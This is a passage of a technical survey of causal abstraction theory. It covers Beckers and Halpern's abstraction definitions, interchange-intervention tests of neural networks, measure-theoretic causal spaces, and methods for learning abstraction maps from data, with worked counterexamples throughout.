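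Averages have a related problem. The variables in the 2017 theorem can be any real numbers. With two causes W1 and W2, W2 can make up any difference, so do(W1 = 5) is compatible with every average, and ω_τ maps it to the empty intervention ∅. This contradicts Beckers and Halpern's claim that ω_τ is defined for exactly the interventions that the theorem allows, none of which sets only part of a group. The square also does not commute, because if U1 = 1 and U2 = 3, the average cause is 2 without intervention and 4 after do(W1 = 5).

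This problem disappears if all the variables have bounded ranges. If each cause lies between 0 and 10, do(W1 = 5) restricts the average to values between 2.5 and 7.5. This neither fixes the average nor allows it to take every value in its range, so ω_τ is undefined and the test excludes the intervention. The sum version passes with binary causes for the same reason, and would fail if X1 and X2 could be any real numbers.

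For equilibria, τ maps the whole history of a process to the value it settles on. The definition requires τ to have a value for every low-level state, but some histories never settle. For example, suppose X(t+1) = ½X(t) + E, where E is constant over time. Fixing X at 5 at every even time step makes X equal 2.5 + E at every odd one, so X keeps alternating unless E is 2.5.

Of the 2017 examples, only the removal of variables without children fully meets the definition of constructive abstraction.

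One possible repair is to let the modeller choose the low-level interventions again. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates constructive abstraction with a given set of low-level interventions, whose images must include every high-level intervention. This definition does not seem to require that the set include do(M = 0) or do(W1 = 5), so the mediator and averages examples could both satisfy it.

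The disadvantage is that a modeller could again leave out inconvenient interventions, such as do(X1 = 0, X2 = 1) in the difference version.

One could avoid this with a fixed rule that allows exactly those interventions that set some of the groups Z1, …, Zn completely and leave all other variables alone. The mediator and the averages would then pass, but the difference version would fail because both ways of setting S to 1 would be allowed.

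### Are strong abstractions always constructive?

Every constructive abstraction is strong by definition. Beckers and Halpern conjecture that the converse also holds, perhaps under "a few minor technical conditions". They do not specify the conditions, and they say they have not proved the conjecture.

Without any extra conditions, the conjecture is false. A counterexample needs only three binary low-level variables. Take the earlier map τ(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 OR x3, x2 OR x3) and the high-level model Y1 = W1, Y2 = W2, but change the low-level model so that X1 = U1, X2 = U2 and X3 is 1 in exactly two cases:

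- X1 = 1, X2 = 0 and U2 = 1.
- X1 = 0, X2 = 1 and U1 = 1.

Unless an intervention sets X3 directly, X3 is 1 only when an intervention sets X1 or X2 to 0, overriding the value its context would give it, while the other variable is 1. Let τ_U map (U1, U2) to (W1, W2) unchanged. The table covers every possible low-level intervention.

| Low-level intervention | Image under ω_τ | (Y1, Y2) by both routes |
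|---|---|---|
| ∅ | ∅ | (U1, U2) |
| do(X1 = 1) or do(X1 = 1, X2 = 0) | do(Y1 = 1) | (1, U2) |
| do(X2 = 1) or do(X1 = 0, X2 = 1) | do(Y2 = 1) | (U1, 1) |
| do(X1 = 1, X2 = 1) | do(Y1 = 1, Y2 = 1) | (1, 1) |
| do(X1 = 0), do(X2 = 0) or do(X1 = 0, X2 = 0) | Undefined | Not part of the test |
| X3 = 0, with or without settings of X1 and X2 | The same settings of Y1 and Y2 | The set values, and U1 or U2 for any variable not set |
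| X3 = 1, with or without settings of X1 and X2 | do(Y1 = 1, Y2 = 1) | (1, 1) |

For example, do(X1 = 1, X2 = 0) has the image do(Y1 = 1), which should leave Y2 equal to U2. It does, because X2 is 0 and X3 equals U2, so Y2 = (0 OR U2) = U2. The square commutes in every row where ω_τ is defined, and the images include every high-level intervention, so this is a strong τ-abstraction. It is not a constructive one, because both Y1 and Y2 depend on X3.

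The example is contrived, since X3 has to recover the value that an intervention has overridden, using the same exogenous variables as X1 and X2. Requiring each exogenous variable to appear in at most one equation would exclude the example. The high-level model is also a constructive abstraction of the same low-level model under another map, which keeps X1 and X2 and ignores X3. The conjecture may therefore still hold under suitable conditions.

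In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) claim to have other counterexamples, described in a framework based on category theory. In one, two real-valued variables A and B together represent two concepts, each corresponding to a direction in the (A, B) plane rather than to A or B alone. Englberger and Dhami assume that one can intervene on either concept separately. Since each concept depends on both variables, τ does not divide A and B into separate groups.

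They do not check this example against Beckers and Halpern's definition of strong abstraction, and it does not meet it. Let the concepts be A + B and A − B. Fixing A alone makes the two concepts depend on each other, because they always add up to 2A, while fixing both A and B fixes both concepts. So no hard intervention on the variables has an intervention on a single concept as its image, but strong abstraction requires such an intervention. Another of their examples represents three concepts as directions in the same plane. It also fails, because a linear map from two numbers to three cannot be surjective. Both examples would need a broader notion of intervention than the 2019 definitions use.

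### Approximate abstraction

Beckers and colleagues extended τ-abstraction to high-level models that are only approximately correct. The modeller chooses a measure of the distance between high-level states, then uses it to compare the results of the two routes around the square for each context and allowed intervention. M_H is a τ-α-approximate abstraction of M_L if, for the best choice of τ_U, the largest of these distances is at most α. With α = 0, this is a τ-abstraction. In the difference version, suppose the distance is the error in S plus the error in Y. No high-level model can then have an α below 1, because it must make the same prediction for do(S = 1) whether the low-level result is Y = 1 or Y = −1. A model that always predicts Y = 0 has an α of exactly 1. For probabilistic models, Beckers and colleagues replace the worst case over contexts with an average. A further version also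 accounts for how likely each way of carrying out a high-level intervention is. Someone who sets a room to 70°F, for instance, is unlikely to superheat one corner and freeze the rest. If people who set S to 1 switch on X1 alone nine times out of ten, and X2 alone otherwise, a model that predicts Y = 1 has an expected error of only 0.2 under do(S = 1). Beckers and colleagues assume that every variable has finitely many values, which avoids the problem with averages, but their version of constructive abstraction still excludes the mediator.

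## Neural networks treated as causal models (2020–2021)

Anyone who runs a neural network can read and overwrite every number inside it, which nobody can do with the climate or an economy. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used this access to test constructive abstraction by experiment. They wrote a simple algorithm as a high-level causal model and tested whether it described how a trained network reaches its answers, using an experimental technique from a 2020 paper by Geiger, Richardson and Potts.

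### From units to equations

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before it, usually by taking a weighted sum and applying a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Treating each unit as a variable and its formula as that variable's equation turns the network into a causal model. A group of units can also form one variable whose value is a vector.

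Geiger and colleagues give a small network that adds three digits x, y and z. Each input variable is a list of ten numbers, with a 1 in the position of the digit and 0 elsewhere. The hidden units and the output are

H1 = x + y, H2 = z, H3 = x + y, O = H1 + H2.

H3 duplicates H1 but has zero weight in the output. The high-level model computes a partial sum P = x + y, copies the third digit as W = z, and outputs the total T = P + W. The map τ reads P from H1, W from H2 and T from O, and ignores H3.

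Every input number is 0 until the user overwrites it. A list of ten zeros does not represent any digit, so τ is undefined for the network's default state. Every allowed intervention therefore sets all three inputs and may set other units too.

The result is a simpler SCM with no exogenous variables or probabilities, in which setting the inputs takes the place of choosing a context. A program can also carry out every low-level intervention, even on a single unit, so the only reason to exclude an intervention is that it has no high-level counterpart.

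### Two definitions that are not equivalent

The 2021 definitions pair each model with a set of allowed interventions, I_L or I_H. They also let τ be partial, so low-level states need not all have a high-level value. The definition of τ-abstraction is otherwise the 2019 one without contexts, so the commuting-square condition becomes τ(M_L(i)) = M_H(ω_τ(i)) for every i in I_L, where M(i) is the solution of model M under intervention i.

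Geiger and colleagues then give two definitions of constructive abstraction and call them equivalent. The first is Beckers and Halpern's. The second requires only a τ-abstraction in which each high-level variable is a function of some subset of the low-level variables.

The addition network meets the second version but not the first, because a strong abstraction must include the empty intervention, which leaves the inputs at zero. The second version also doesn't require the subsets to be disjoint. Taken literally, it allows the earlier map (x1 OR x3, x2 OR x3) when every allowed intervention sets X3 to 0, even though both high-level variables depend on X3.

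In the 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define constructive abstraction more clearly. They start from an alignment, which assigns each high-level variable a separate group of low-level variables and a value map, possibly partial, for that group. The map ω covers only interventions that set whole groups and leave the unaligned variables alone. M_H is a constructive abstraction if it is an exact transformation under the resulting τ and ω. This is the fixed rule that would let a model omit a mediator, such as a drug's concentration in the blood. Their preprint still defines ω in the 2019 way, so it doesn't allow a model to omit mediators.

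### Swapping activations between inputs

The experimental test is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on a source input and records the activation at some location L. They then run it on a base input, but overwrite L with the recorded activation. The same operation on the high-level model gives the variable V the value it would have on the source input. For a base a and a source a', the test is whether the outputs agree:

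network output on a with L ← L(a') = model output on a with V ← V(a').

With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the high-level model sets P to 9 and outputs 9 + 3 = 12. Overwriting H1 with 9 also gives 12, so the test succeeds for H1. Overwriting H3 with 9 leaves the output at 6, so it fails for H3.

H3 nevertheless contains the same information as H1. A probe, a program trained to read information from activations, would find x + y in either unit. Geiger and colleagues use a similar network to show that a probe can find information that the network does not use.

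### When success proves abstraction

The main formal result concerns a high-level model with inputs, one intermediate variable V and an output. It states that the model is a constructive abstraction of the network if the interchange test at L succeeds for every pair of inputs. The two models determine the value map for L, which takes the activation of L on each input to the value of V on that input. The map is undefined for activations that no input produces.

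If the experimenter sets the input to e and leaves L alone, L has the activation for e, which the value map translates correctly by definition. The outputs agree because the test also succeeds when base and source are both e. If the experimenter also sets L to an activation that has a value, that activation comes from some source e', and the test with base e and source e' guarantees that the outputs agree. If the experimenter sets the output itself, the outputs agree automatically.

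This argument holds only if the value map exists. Suppose the input is 0, 1 or 2, V copies it, and the output is 1 if V is positive and 0 otherwise. A network whose hidden unit records only whether the input is positive passes every test. But the activation 1 would have to stand for both V = 1 and V = 2, so no value map exists and the model is not an abstraction. The tests miss this because they compare only outputs. In the 2025 version, Geiger and colleagues note that the abstraction fails when two inputs produce the same activation but different high-level values.

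The 2021 result also holds only if the allowed interventions leave unaligned units alone, as the journal version requires. The 2021 proof allows every intervention for which ω_τ is defined, including those that overwrite units τ ignores. The high-level model predicts that overwriting these units has no effect. In a deep network, however, they include the layers between L and the output, and overwriting those layers can change the answer even if the tests at L succeed.

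With several intermediate variables, testing each one separately is not generally enough. Geiger and colleagues suggest that one can test H1 and H2 separately in the addition network and then conclude that the model is a constructive abstraction, which is correct for their network but not for all others. A counterexample is a network in which H3 stores all three digits and the output is H1 + H2, unless both H1 and H2 disagree with H3, in which case the output is 0. Overwriting either H1 or H2 alone gives the right answer, but overwriting both can give 0. The experimenter therefore has to test joint replacements too, which takes many more experiments. For a task with 81 possible inputs and two intermediate variables, there are 81² = 6,561 experiments with one source input and 81³ = 531,441 with two, according to the 2025 paper.

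### Activations that no input produces

Interchange interventions copy each activation from a real run, so they can only set activations to values that some input produces. The experimenter could set H1 to 2.5 in the addition network, and on the input (1, 2, 3) the output would be 5.5. But no two digits add up to 2.5, so the high-level model has no intervention to compare this with. Therefore, even if every possible interchange test succeeds, the results don't predict what happens when someone scales an activation up or adds noise to it.

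The restriction makes abstraction easier to achieve. A hidden vector of real numbers has infinitely many possible values, and a value map could hardly match all of them sensibly to values in a short algorithm. A partial value map only has to cover the values that occur when the network runs normally.

### A test on language models

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks that judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences contain quantifiers, negation and modifiers, and a known tree-shaped algorithm computes the right answer by comparing matching phrases. One network, based on the language model BERT, answered 88.5% of test examples correctly, and the other, an older type called a BiLSTM, answered 46.3% correctly.

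For each intermediate step of the algorithm, they took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and tested all one million ordered pairs at each candidate location. Since they did not expect every test to succeed, they looked for the largest subset of examples in which every pair succeeded in both directions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network on that subset. For almost all steps, they found substantial subsets for BERT and much smaller ones for the BiLSTM. Probes detected information about the object phrases at nearly every location in BERT, but interchange interventions succeeded at only a few.

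The size of a subset somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers chose both the subset and the location after seeing the results. They also required only one pair in the subset for which the algorithm predicted a changed answer. For the other pairs, the algorithm might predict no change, and a location that has no effect on the answer would pass those tests too.

### The larger of two numbers

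A network that computes the larger of two positive numbers shows how a high-level model can predict every output and still fail as an abstraction. Its hidden units and output are

H1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), H2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), H3 = x1 + x2, O = ½(H1 + H2 + H3).

H1 + H2 is the distance between the inputs, and adding this distance to the sum of the inputs gives twice the larger input. For the inputs (1, 2), the hidden units have the values (0, 1, 3) and the output is 2.

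Merging the three hidden units into one vector-valued variable H gives a constructive abstraction. The only change is that one can no longer intervene on a single hidden unit. Setting H to a vector is the same as setting all three units, and in both models the output is half the sum of the three values.

H can be reduced to a variable B that records only whether x1 is larger. The natural high-level equation is O = x1 if B = 1 and O = x2 if B = 0, which gives the right output for every input. But if the inputs are (1, 2) and someone sets the hidden units to (5, 0, 3), the network outputs 4. H1 is positive, so B = 1 and the high-level model outputs x1, which is 1.

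No pair of positive inputs produces (5, 0, 3), so a partial value map could exclude this intervention. The coarse model still fails on activations that do occur. The inputs (5, 2) produce (3, 0, 7), and copying these activations into a run on (1, 2) gives 5, while the coarse model again gives 1. Changing the equation for O would not help, because the inputs (6, 2) also have B = 1, and copying their activations into the same run gives 6.

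The journal version by Geiger and colleagues presents a similar reduction as a constructive abstraction. It has three steps:

1. Drop H3, which changes the output equation to O = ½(H1 + H2 + x1 + x2).
2. Merge H1 and H2 into one variable.
3. Reduce that variable to whether x1 is at least as large as x2.

The paper claims that each step gives a constructive abstraction of the model before it. The first two steps do so under the journal's definition. Under the preprint's definition, even the first step fails, because setting H3 to 0 on the inputs (1, 2) lowers the output from 2 to ½, whereas the simplified model predicts no change.

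The third step fails under both definitions. As printed, its value map returns 1 when H1 ≥ 0, which is true of every ReLU output, so it returns 1 even when x2 is larger. The intended condition was presumably H1 > 0, but the claim still fails with that correction. The table shows four runs on the inputs (1, 2), with H3 computed from its equation.

| Source input | (H1, H2) | Network output | Coarse model's output |
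|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (4, 5) | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (6, 1) | (5, 0) | 4 | 1 |

The last two rows have the same value of B but different network outputs, so no equation for O can match both. The coarse model would be an exact transformation if interventions were allowed only on the inputs. But the definition of constructive abstraction also includes interventions on the hidden group, so the claim in the paper is wrong.

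The failure occurs for most pairs of inputs. An interchange intervention on H1 and H2 gives matching outputs only if x1 − x2 is the same for the base and the source. If x1 and x2 are whole numbers from 1 to 10, this holds for 670 of the 10,000 ordered pairs of base and source inputs. Geiger and colleagues call the proportion of interchange interventions with matching outputs the interchange intervention accuracy, so the accuracy here is 6.7%. Without interventions, the coarse model predicts the output correctly for all 100 inputs.

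A different reduction of H1 and H2 works. Let D = H1 + H2, with the high-level equations D = |x1 − x2| and O = ½(x1 + x2 + D). Setting (H1, H2) to (5, 0) or to (0, 5) has the same effect on the output, so both settings can map to D = 5, as in the sum version of the test case. D keeps the size of the difference between the inputs and discards the only information B kept, which is which input is larger.

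## Abstraction between causal spaces in measure theory (2023–2024)

An exact transformation compares two models only by the distributions that their interventions induce, so the equations matter only because they produce those distributions. In *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality*, Park, Schölkopf and colleagues (2023) dropped the equations and started from the distributions. They extended Kolmogorov's axioms of probability to cover the effects of actions, and called the resulting object a causal space. Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf (2024) then defined maps between causal spaces, including abstractions, in *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces*.

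### Causal kernels

A causal space has four parts:

- A set of complete states, each of which gives a value to every variable in a set T. T may be infinite.
- A collection of events, which are sets of states. If there are finitely many states, every set of states can be an event. For real-valued variables, measure theory leaves out some sets, because one cannot consistently give all of them a probability.
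- A probability measure P, which gives the probability of each event when nobody intervenes.
- A causal kernel K_G for every set G of variables. K_G(v, A) is the probability of the event A after someone sets the variables in G to the values they have in the state v. It depends on v only through those values.

The kernels obey two axioms:

1. K_∅(v, A) = P(A), so setting nothing changes nothing.
2. If the event A concerns only variables in G, then K_G(v, A and B) equals K_G(v, B) when v is in A, and 0 otherwise. In other words, the variables in G take exactly the values that the intervention gives them.

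Park and colleagues illustrate this with the altitude and temperature of a random place. Here is a version with two values for each variable and invented numbers:

| | Low, warm | Low, cold | High, warm | High, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention (P) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Set altitude to low | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Set altitude to high | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Set temperature to warm | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
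| Set temperature to cold | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The second and third rows are the kernel for altitude, and the last two are the kernel for temperature. The kernel for both variables together gives probability 1 to whichever state someone sets. Raising a place makes it more likely to be cold, but cooling it doesn't change its altitude.

The second axiom fixes only the zeros in the last four rows. The modeller chooses how to split the remaining probability in each row, whatever P is. An SCM is more constrained because setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else. Places that are already high would stay as they are, so after setting the altitude to high, the probability of cold would be at least 0.4 and the probability of warm at least 0.1. The probability of cold would therefore lie between 0.4 and 0.9 in any SCM with this P, even one with hidden variables, whereas a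 causal space allows any value from 0 to 1. Park and colleagues regard this separation of P from the kernels as an advantage, but it also allows kernels that make sense only if setting a variable has side effects.

Every acyclic SCM gives a causal space whose kernels are the distributions induced by all of the SCM's hard interventions. Different SCMs can give the same space. For example, the two earlier models of X and Y give the same space because they agree on every intervention, even though they imply different counterfactuals.

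### Hidden causes, cycles and continuous time

Park and colleagues name three situations that they think SCMs represent badly, one of which is correlation without causation. For example, ice cream sales and shark attacks rise and fall together, although neither causes the other. An SCM with only these two variables and independent exogenous variables cannot represent this, because without an arrow there is no correlation. The modeller has to add temperature, and then perhaps the state of the economy. In a causal space, P can make the two variables dependent while the kernel for each variable leaves the other's distribution as it is in P. But the objection applies only to SCMs with independent exogenous variables. Rubenstein and colleagues allow correlated ones, so their models can represent this case with two variables.

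Causal spaces can also represent cycles, such as the one between the amount of rice on a market and its price. In Park and colleagues' example, holding the supply at 3 million tonnes brings the price to around 4,500 won per kilogram, while fixing the price at 6,000 won leads farmers to supply around 4 million tonnes. Cyclic equations may have no solution or several, whereas a causal space includes the distribution for each intervention. These distributions are guaranteed to exist only because the modeller supplies them instead of deriving them from equations.

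The strongest case for causal spaces is continuous time. Brownian motion is a random path whose change over any interval is normally distributed, with variance equal to the interval's length. An SCM would need an equation for the value at each moment in terms of its direct causes. But there is always another moment between any two, and fixing the value there removes the earlier value's effect on the later one, so no earlier value is a direct cause. Kernels avoid this problem. If someone sets the path to x at time s, its value at a later time t is normal with mean x and variance t − s, and its values before s keep their original distribution. Observing the path at x, by contrast, would also give evidence about the earlier values.

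### Maps between causal spaces

A causal transformation consists of two maps, ρ and κ. The map ρ assigns each low-level variable to a high-level variable. For a set G of high-level variables, ρ⁻¹(G) is the set of low-level variables that ρ assigns to members of G. The map κ takes each low-level state to a probability distribution over high-level states. If κ involves no randomness, it is a function τ from low-level to high-level states.

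Let K and P belong to the low-level space, and K' and P' to the high-level one. For a function τ, Buchholz and colleagues require that:

1. The values of the high-level variables in G depend only on the low-level variables in ρ⁻¹(G).
2. The pushforward of P through τ is P'.
3. K_{ρ⁻¹(G)}(v, τ⁻¹(A)) = K'_G(τ(v), A), where τ⁻¹(A) is the set of low-level states that τ maps into A.

The third condition, interventional consistency, must hold for every low-level state v, even one with probability zero. G can be any set of high-level variables to which ρ assigns something, and A can be any event about such variables. When κ is random, both sides become averages over its results.

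The transformation is an abstraction if ρ is surjective, so that every high-level variable has a group. It is a perfect abstraction if, in addition, κ is a surjective function τ.

In the test case, ρ assigns X1 and X2 to S, and Y to itself. The sum version is a perfect abstraction. The difference version again fails because K'_S cannot match both ways of setting S to 1. It fails even if X2 is always 0, because the condition also covers states that never occur. The modeller also cannot choose an intervention map that sets Y together with S, because ρ determines which variables an intervention sets.

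Buchholz and colleagues give a larger example, with independent standard normal noise:

X1 = N1, X2 = N2, Y1 = 3X1 + X2 + U1, Y2 = X2 + U2.

The high-level variables are X = X1 + X2 and Y = Y1 + 2Y2. Adding up the equations gives Y = 3X + U1 + 2U2, so only the sum X1 + X2 matters. The high-level model is Y = 3X + U, where X has variance 2 and U has variance 5. Counting Y2 twice is essential, because Y1 + Y2 would contain 3X1 + 2X2, which X does not determine. Buchholz and colleagues also call it crucial that all the distributions are Gaussian, but the argument works for any independent noise if U has the distribution of U1 + 2U2.

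### Interventions on whole groups

In the low-level space, the third condition covers only interventions that set whole groups, although Buchholz and colleagues write that they consider all possible interventions instead of a reduced set. It does not cover do(X1 = 1) in the test case, for example. Because of this restriction, the averages in the 2017 theorem are perfect abstractions, but they are not strong abstractions when the variables are unbounded.

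The definition has no group for ignored variables, because ρ must assign every low-level variable to some high-level one. A high-level model can still omit a mediator between X and Y that affects only Y, by assigning the mediator to Y's group and defining τ so that it doesn't depend on the mediator's value. Intervening on this group also sets Y, so the mediator's value no longer matters.

This does not work for a common cause of X and Y. If it belongs to X's group, setting that group to different values can change Y while X stays the same. If it belongs to Y's group, the same problem arises for X. Omitting a common cause is therefore not a perfect abstraction, although the 2017 definition permits it when nobody intervenes on that variable.

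### Uniqueness and composition

Given surjective τ and ρ, at most one high-level causal space makes them a perfect abstraction. P' must be the pushforward of P, and the third condition fixes every kernel because τ is surjective. Buchholz and colleagues prove that such a space exists if the effect of setting a group, as described by the high-level variables, depends only on the group's high-level values. These results answer, for causal spaces, Rubenstein and colleagues' question of what a low-level model and τ imply about the high-level model.

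The high-level model consists of kernels, not equations, and may be cyclic even if the low-level model is not. For example, suppose X1 affects Y1 and Y2 affects X2, with no other effects. If X is the pair (X1, X2) and Y is the pair (Y1, Y2), then setting either one changes the other.

Under a perfect abstraction, if one group of low-level variables has no causal effect on another, then the high-level variables corresponding to the first group have no effect on those corresponding to the second. The converse is false, because a high-level space with a single state has no causal effects even when the low-level space does.

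Two causal transformations compose if the first is an abstraction. If the first adds variables, composition can fail. Buchholz and colleagues show this with the model X1 = N1, X2 = N2 and Y = X1 + X2 + N_Y, again with standard normal noise. They embed the space of X1 and Y in the full space by drawing X2 from its distribution given X1 and Y, and then replace X1 and X2 with their sum. For X1 = x and Y = y, the sum has mean (x + y)/2, which depends on y, but the first condition allows the sum to depend only on X1. Exact transformations always compose, but they do not include embeddings of this kind.

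### Including a subsystem

Unlike coarsening, which merges states, an inclusion goes from a smaller space to a larger one. It leaves the original variables unchanged and uses κ to fill in the values of the added variables at random.

The simplest inclusion adds an unrelated system by taking the product of two causal spaces. The product contains the variables of both spaces, and each of its kernels multiplies the probabilities given by one kernel from each space, so neither part affects the other. κ includes the first space in the product by keeping the first space's state and drawing the second space's state from the second space's P.

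Inclusion can also relate a model of X and Y to one that adds a mediator M and a common cause H:

H = N_H, X = H + N_X, M = X + N_M, Y = M + H + N_Y.

Here κ draws M and H from their distribution given X and Y. This is a causal transformation because the two spaces give X and Y the same distribution after any intervention on them. The theory can therefore include common causes when the map goes from the small model to the large one.

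Inclusion puts little constraint on the added variables, because the third condition concerns only events about the original ones. If all the noise is standard normal, setting X to 5 leaves the mean of H at 0. But κ gives H a mean of 2, because under κ the new value of X counts as evidence about H.

### Comparison with exact transformations

| | Exact transformation | Causal transformation |
|---|---|---|
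| Map between states | A function τ | κ, which may be random |
| Map between interventions | Any surjective, order-preserving ω | Determined by ρ and κ |
| Low-level interventions | The modeller's list | All settings of whole groups |
| Direction | To a summary of the same system | To a summary or a larger system |

Beckers and Halpern's objection about unrelated models applies to abstractions between causal spaces in general, though not to perfect ones. Buchholz and colleagues argue that it does not apply to causal transformations. The earlier map τ from the light-bulb model to the cholesterol model sends every state to w, the only state the cholesterol model is ever in. If ρ matches the three light-bulb variables in any order with HDL, LDL and heart disease, the pushforward is correct, and setting any of the cholesterol model's variables to their values in w leaves it in w. All three conditions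 therefore hold, and the cholesterol model counts as an abstraction of the light bulbs. Only the requirement that τ be surjective, which applies to perfect abstractions, rules this out. Buchholz and colleagues note that their condition does not restrict the high-level kernels at states outside the support of P'.

Without equations, one also cannot compare the models context by context. For example, if one drug cures half of all patients and another cures the other half, setting either drug gives the same probability of recovery. A high-level variable can therefore record that a patient took one of them without recording which. This is a perfect abstraction, but it is not a τ-abstraction if both drugs are allowed interventions, because only one drug works for each patient. Park and colleagues mostly left such counterfactuals to later work, and *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) extends causal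 spaces to cover them.

Equations also give a much shorter description. A causal space with ten binary variables specifies a distribution for each of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 interventions, since each variable can be set to 0, set to 1 or left alone, while an SCM has ten equations and a distribution over contexts. Park and colleagues concede that causal spaces are harder to interpret than existing frameworks, which also express more clearly the assumptions needed to infer effects from observational data. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) restores some of this structure by including a causal graph in its definition of a product causal space.

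Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, do not use an abstraction map. They ask whether setting some variables changes the probability of an event in the original space, such as a language model's output being about sports. In the difference version of the test case, with fair coins, Y = 1 has probability 1/4 without intervention, 1 after setting (X1, X2) to (1, 0), and 0 after setting it to (0, 1). Both settings affect the event, and the method does not require defining what it means to set S to 1. But it does not produce a high-level model that could be used in place of the original.

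## Learning the map between two models from data (2022–2026)

Every definition so far is a test for a map that someone has already chosen. But two laboratories may model the same process at different levels of detail without knowing how their variables' values correspond. Causal abstraction learning is the task of finding τ from the two models, or from data about them. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas outlined a hierarchy of such problems in 2022, and the first algorithm for learning a map between two SCMs followed in January 2023.

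### The objective

A learning algorithm needs a measure of how far the square is from commuting. Let d be a distance between distributions, and let q(i) be the weight given to the low-level intervention i. The abstraction error of a map τ is

e(τ) = Σ_i q(i) · d(τ(D_L(i)), D_H(ω(i))),

and the goal is to find the τ with the smallest error. Some methods use the largest distance instead of the weighted sum. If every allowed intervention has a positive weight, an error of 0 means that τ is interventionally consistent.

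Learning the best map for each intervention separately can produce maps that conflict. Suppose X, Y and Z are binary in both models, Y copies X, and Z copies Y. We are given which variables correspond, but not which values do. A map gets the effect of X on Y right if it keeps the values of both variables or swaps 0 and 1 in both. The same is true for the effect of Y on Z. If the map learned for the first effect keeps the values and the map learned for the second swaps them, they conflict on Y, and choosing either map for Y makes one of the effects wrong. A consistent map has to keep the values of all three variables or swap them all.

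### Joint learning and battery coatings

Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023), in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, learn the maps for all the effects at once. They assume that both models are fully known and that their variables take finitely many values. The user supplies an alignment without its value maps, stating which low-level variables matter and which high-level variable each belongs to. The algorithm then finds the value maps, which determine ω.

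Each value map is a table of zeros and ones, with a column for each setting of the low-level group and a row for each high-level value. Every column contains exactly one 1, and every row contains at least one, so the map is surjective. In one small example, three tables map four values to three, three to two, and two to two. This gives 36 × 6 × 2 = 432 combinations, and a program can check them all. The battery problem below has about 1.6 × 10²⁰ combinations.

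For larger problems, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Allow table entries between 0 and 1, with each column adding up to 1.
2. For each chosen pair of cause and effect, measure how far the square is from commuting, and take the largest distance.
3. Add a penalty for high-level values that no low-level value maps to.
4. Adjust all the tables together by gradient descent, with a setting that pushes the entries towards 0 or 1.
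5. Repeat from several random starting points and keep the best result.

The penalty prevents trivial solutions, such as sending every value to 0, which makes the error zero in the copying example. In one test, removing the penalty reduced the total error from 0.72 to 0.68, but the average distance from the best surjective map rose from 3 to 5.

Zennaro and colleagues tested the method on four small models of smoking and lung cancer, for which exhaustive search could find the best map. They compared the method with solving each square independently and with solving the squares in sequence, keeping the maps already found.

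| Approach | Distance from the best map | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.25 ± 2.06 | 0.50 ± 0.31 |
| Sequential | 1.45 ± 1.55 | 0.28 ± 0.09 |
| Joint | 0.85 ± 0.64 | 0.24 ± 0.03 |

The joint approach did best on average, but its lead over the sequential one is small compared with the variation in the results.

The real-world application concerns electrodes for lithium-ion batteries. A French group, LRCS, and a British group, WMG, had measured how a gap in the coating machine affects the mass of coating on the electrode. After processing, LRCS had 64 measurements at three gap sizes. WMG had 239 measurements at six gap sizes, two of which were extrapolated, and recorded the mass at two locations. Neither group had a complete causal model, so Zennaro and colleagues estimated both models from the observed frequencies.

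They used the learned map to convert the WMG data to the LRCS format and predicted the coating mass at a gap size left out of the LRCS training data. Adding the converted data, which included that gap size, reduced the mean squared error from 1.86 to 0.22. This reduction probably overstates the map's value because, as they describe the procedure, they learned the map from all the LRCS data, so the measurements they later left out had already influenced the conversion.

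### Optimal transport without the equations

*Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues, 2023) removed the need to know the equations. Its method, COTA, requires both causal graphs, a list of interventions, ω, and samples from both models under each intervention. It also assumes no hidden common causes.

Optimal transport turns one distribution into another while minimizing the total penalty for moving probability between states. A transport plan specifies how much probability moves from each low-level state to each high-level state. COTA computes one plan for each pair of interventions i and ω(i), then averages the plans into a single map. The map can be random, so a low-level state may have several possible high-level values.

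The cost of moving probability from a low-level state x to a high-level state x' is the number of allowed interventions minus the number of interventions i for which x is compatible with i and x' is compatible with ω(i). The five interventions in the sum version of the test case are ∅ and the four joint settings of X1 and X2. The state (1, 0, 1) is compatible with ∅ and do(X1 = 1, X2 = 0). Moving it to a state with S = 1 costs 5 − 2 = 3, while moving it to one with S = 0 or 2 costs 5 − 1 = 4, so the cost favours maps that agree with ω.

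COTA adds a penalty to link the separate plans. In a model without hidden common causes, one can compute the distribution under an intervention from the distribution without it, and the penalty measures departures from this rule. The published formula also requires every plan to match the sampled distributions exactly. Since the penalty depends on the plans only through those distributions, it should be the same for every permitted plan and not affect which plans are chosen. But Felekis and colleagues report lower errors when the penalty has some weight. Their program may enforce the match less strictly, or the weight may act indirectly by leaving less weight for the other terms in the objective, since all the weights must add up to 1.

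Their tests left out one pair of distributions, learned the map from the rest, and measured the error on the missing pair. On a small model in which smoking causes tar deposits and tar causes cancer, COTA had an error of 0.010. Computing the plans independently with the same cost gave 0.013, while using COTA with a conventional cost gave 0.087, so the cost based on ω mattered much more than linking the plans. The cost based on ω did slightly worse than the conventional one when there were only two interventions, and much worse on the battery data (0.379 against 0.220). On LUCAS, a larger synthetic model of lung cancer, the best version of COTA had an error of 0.263, compared with 0.294 for the best independent method. The two methods tied when error was measured with another distance.

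Felekis and colleagues also repeated the battery predictions. The table gives the mean squared errors.

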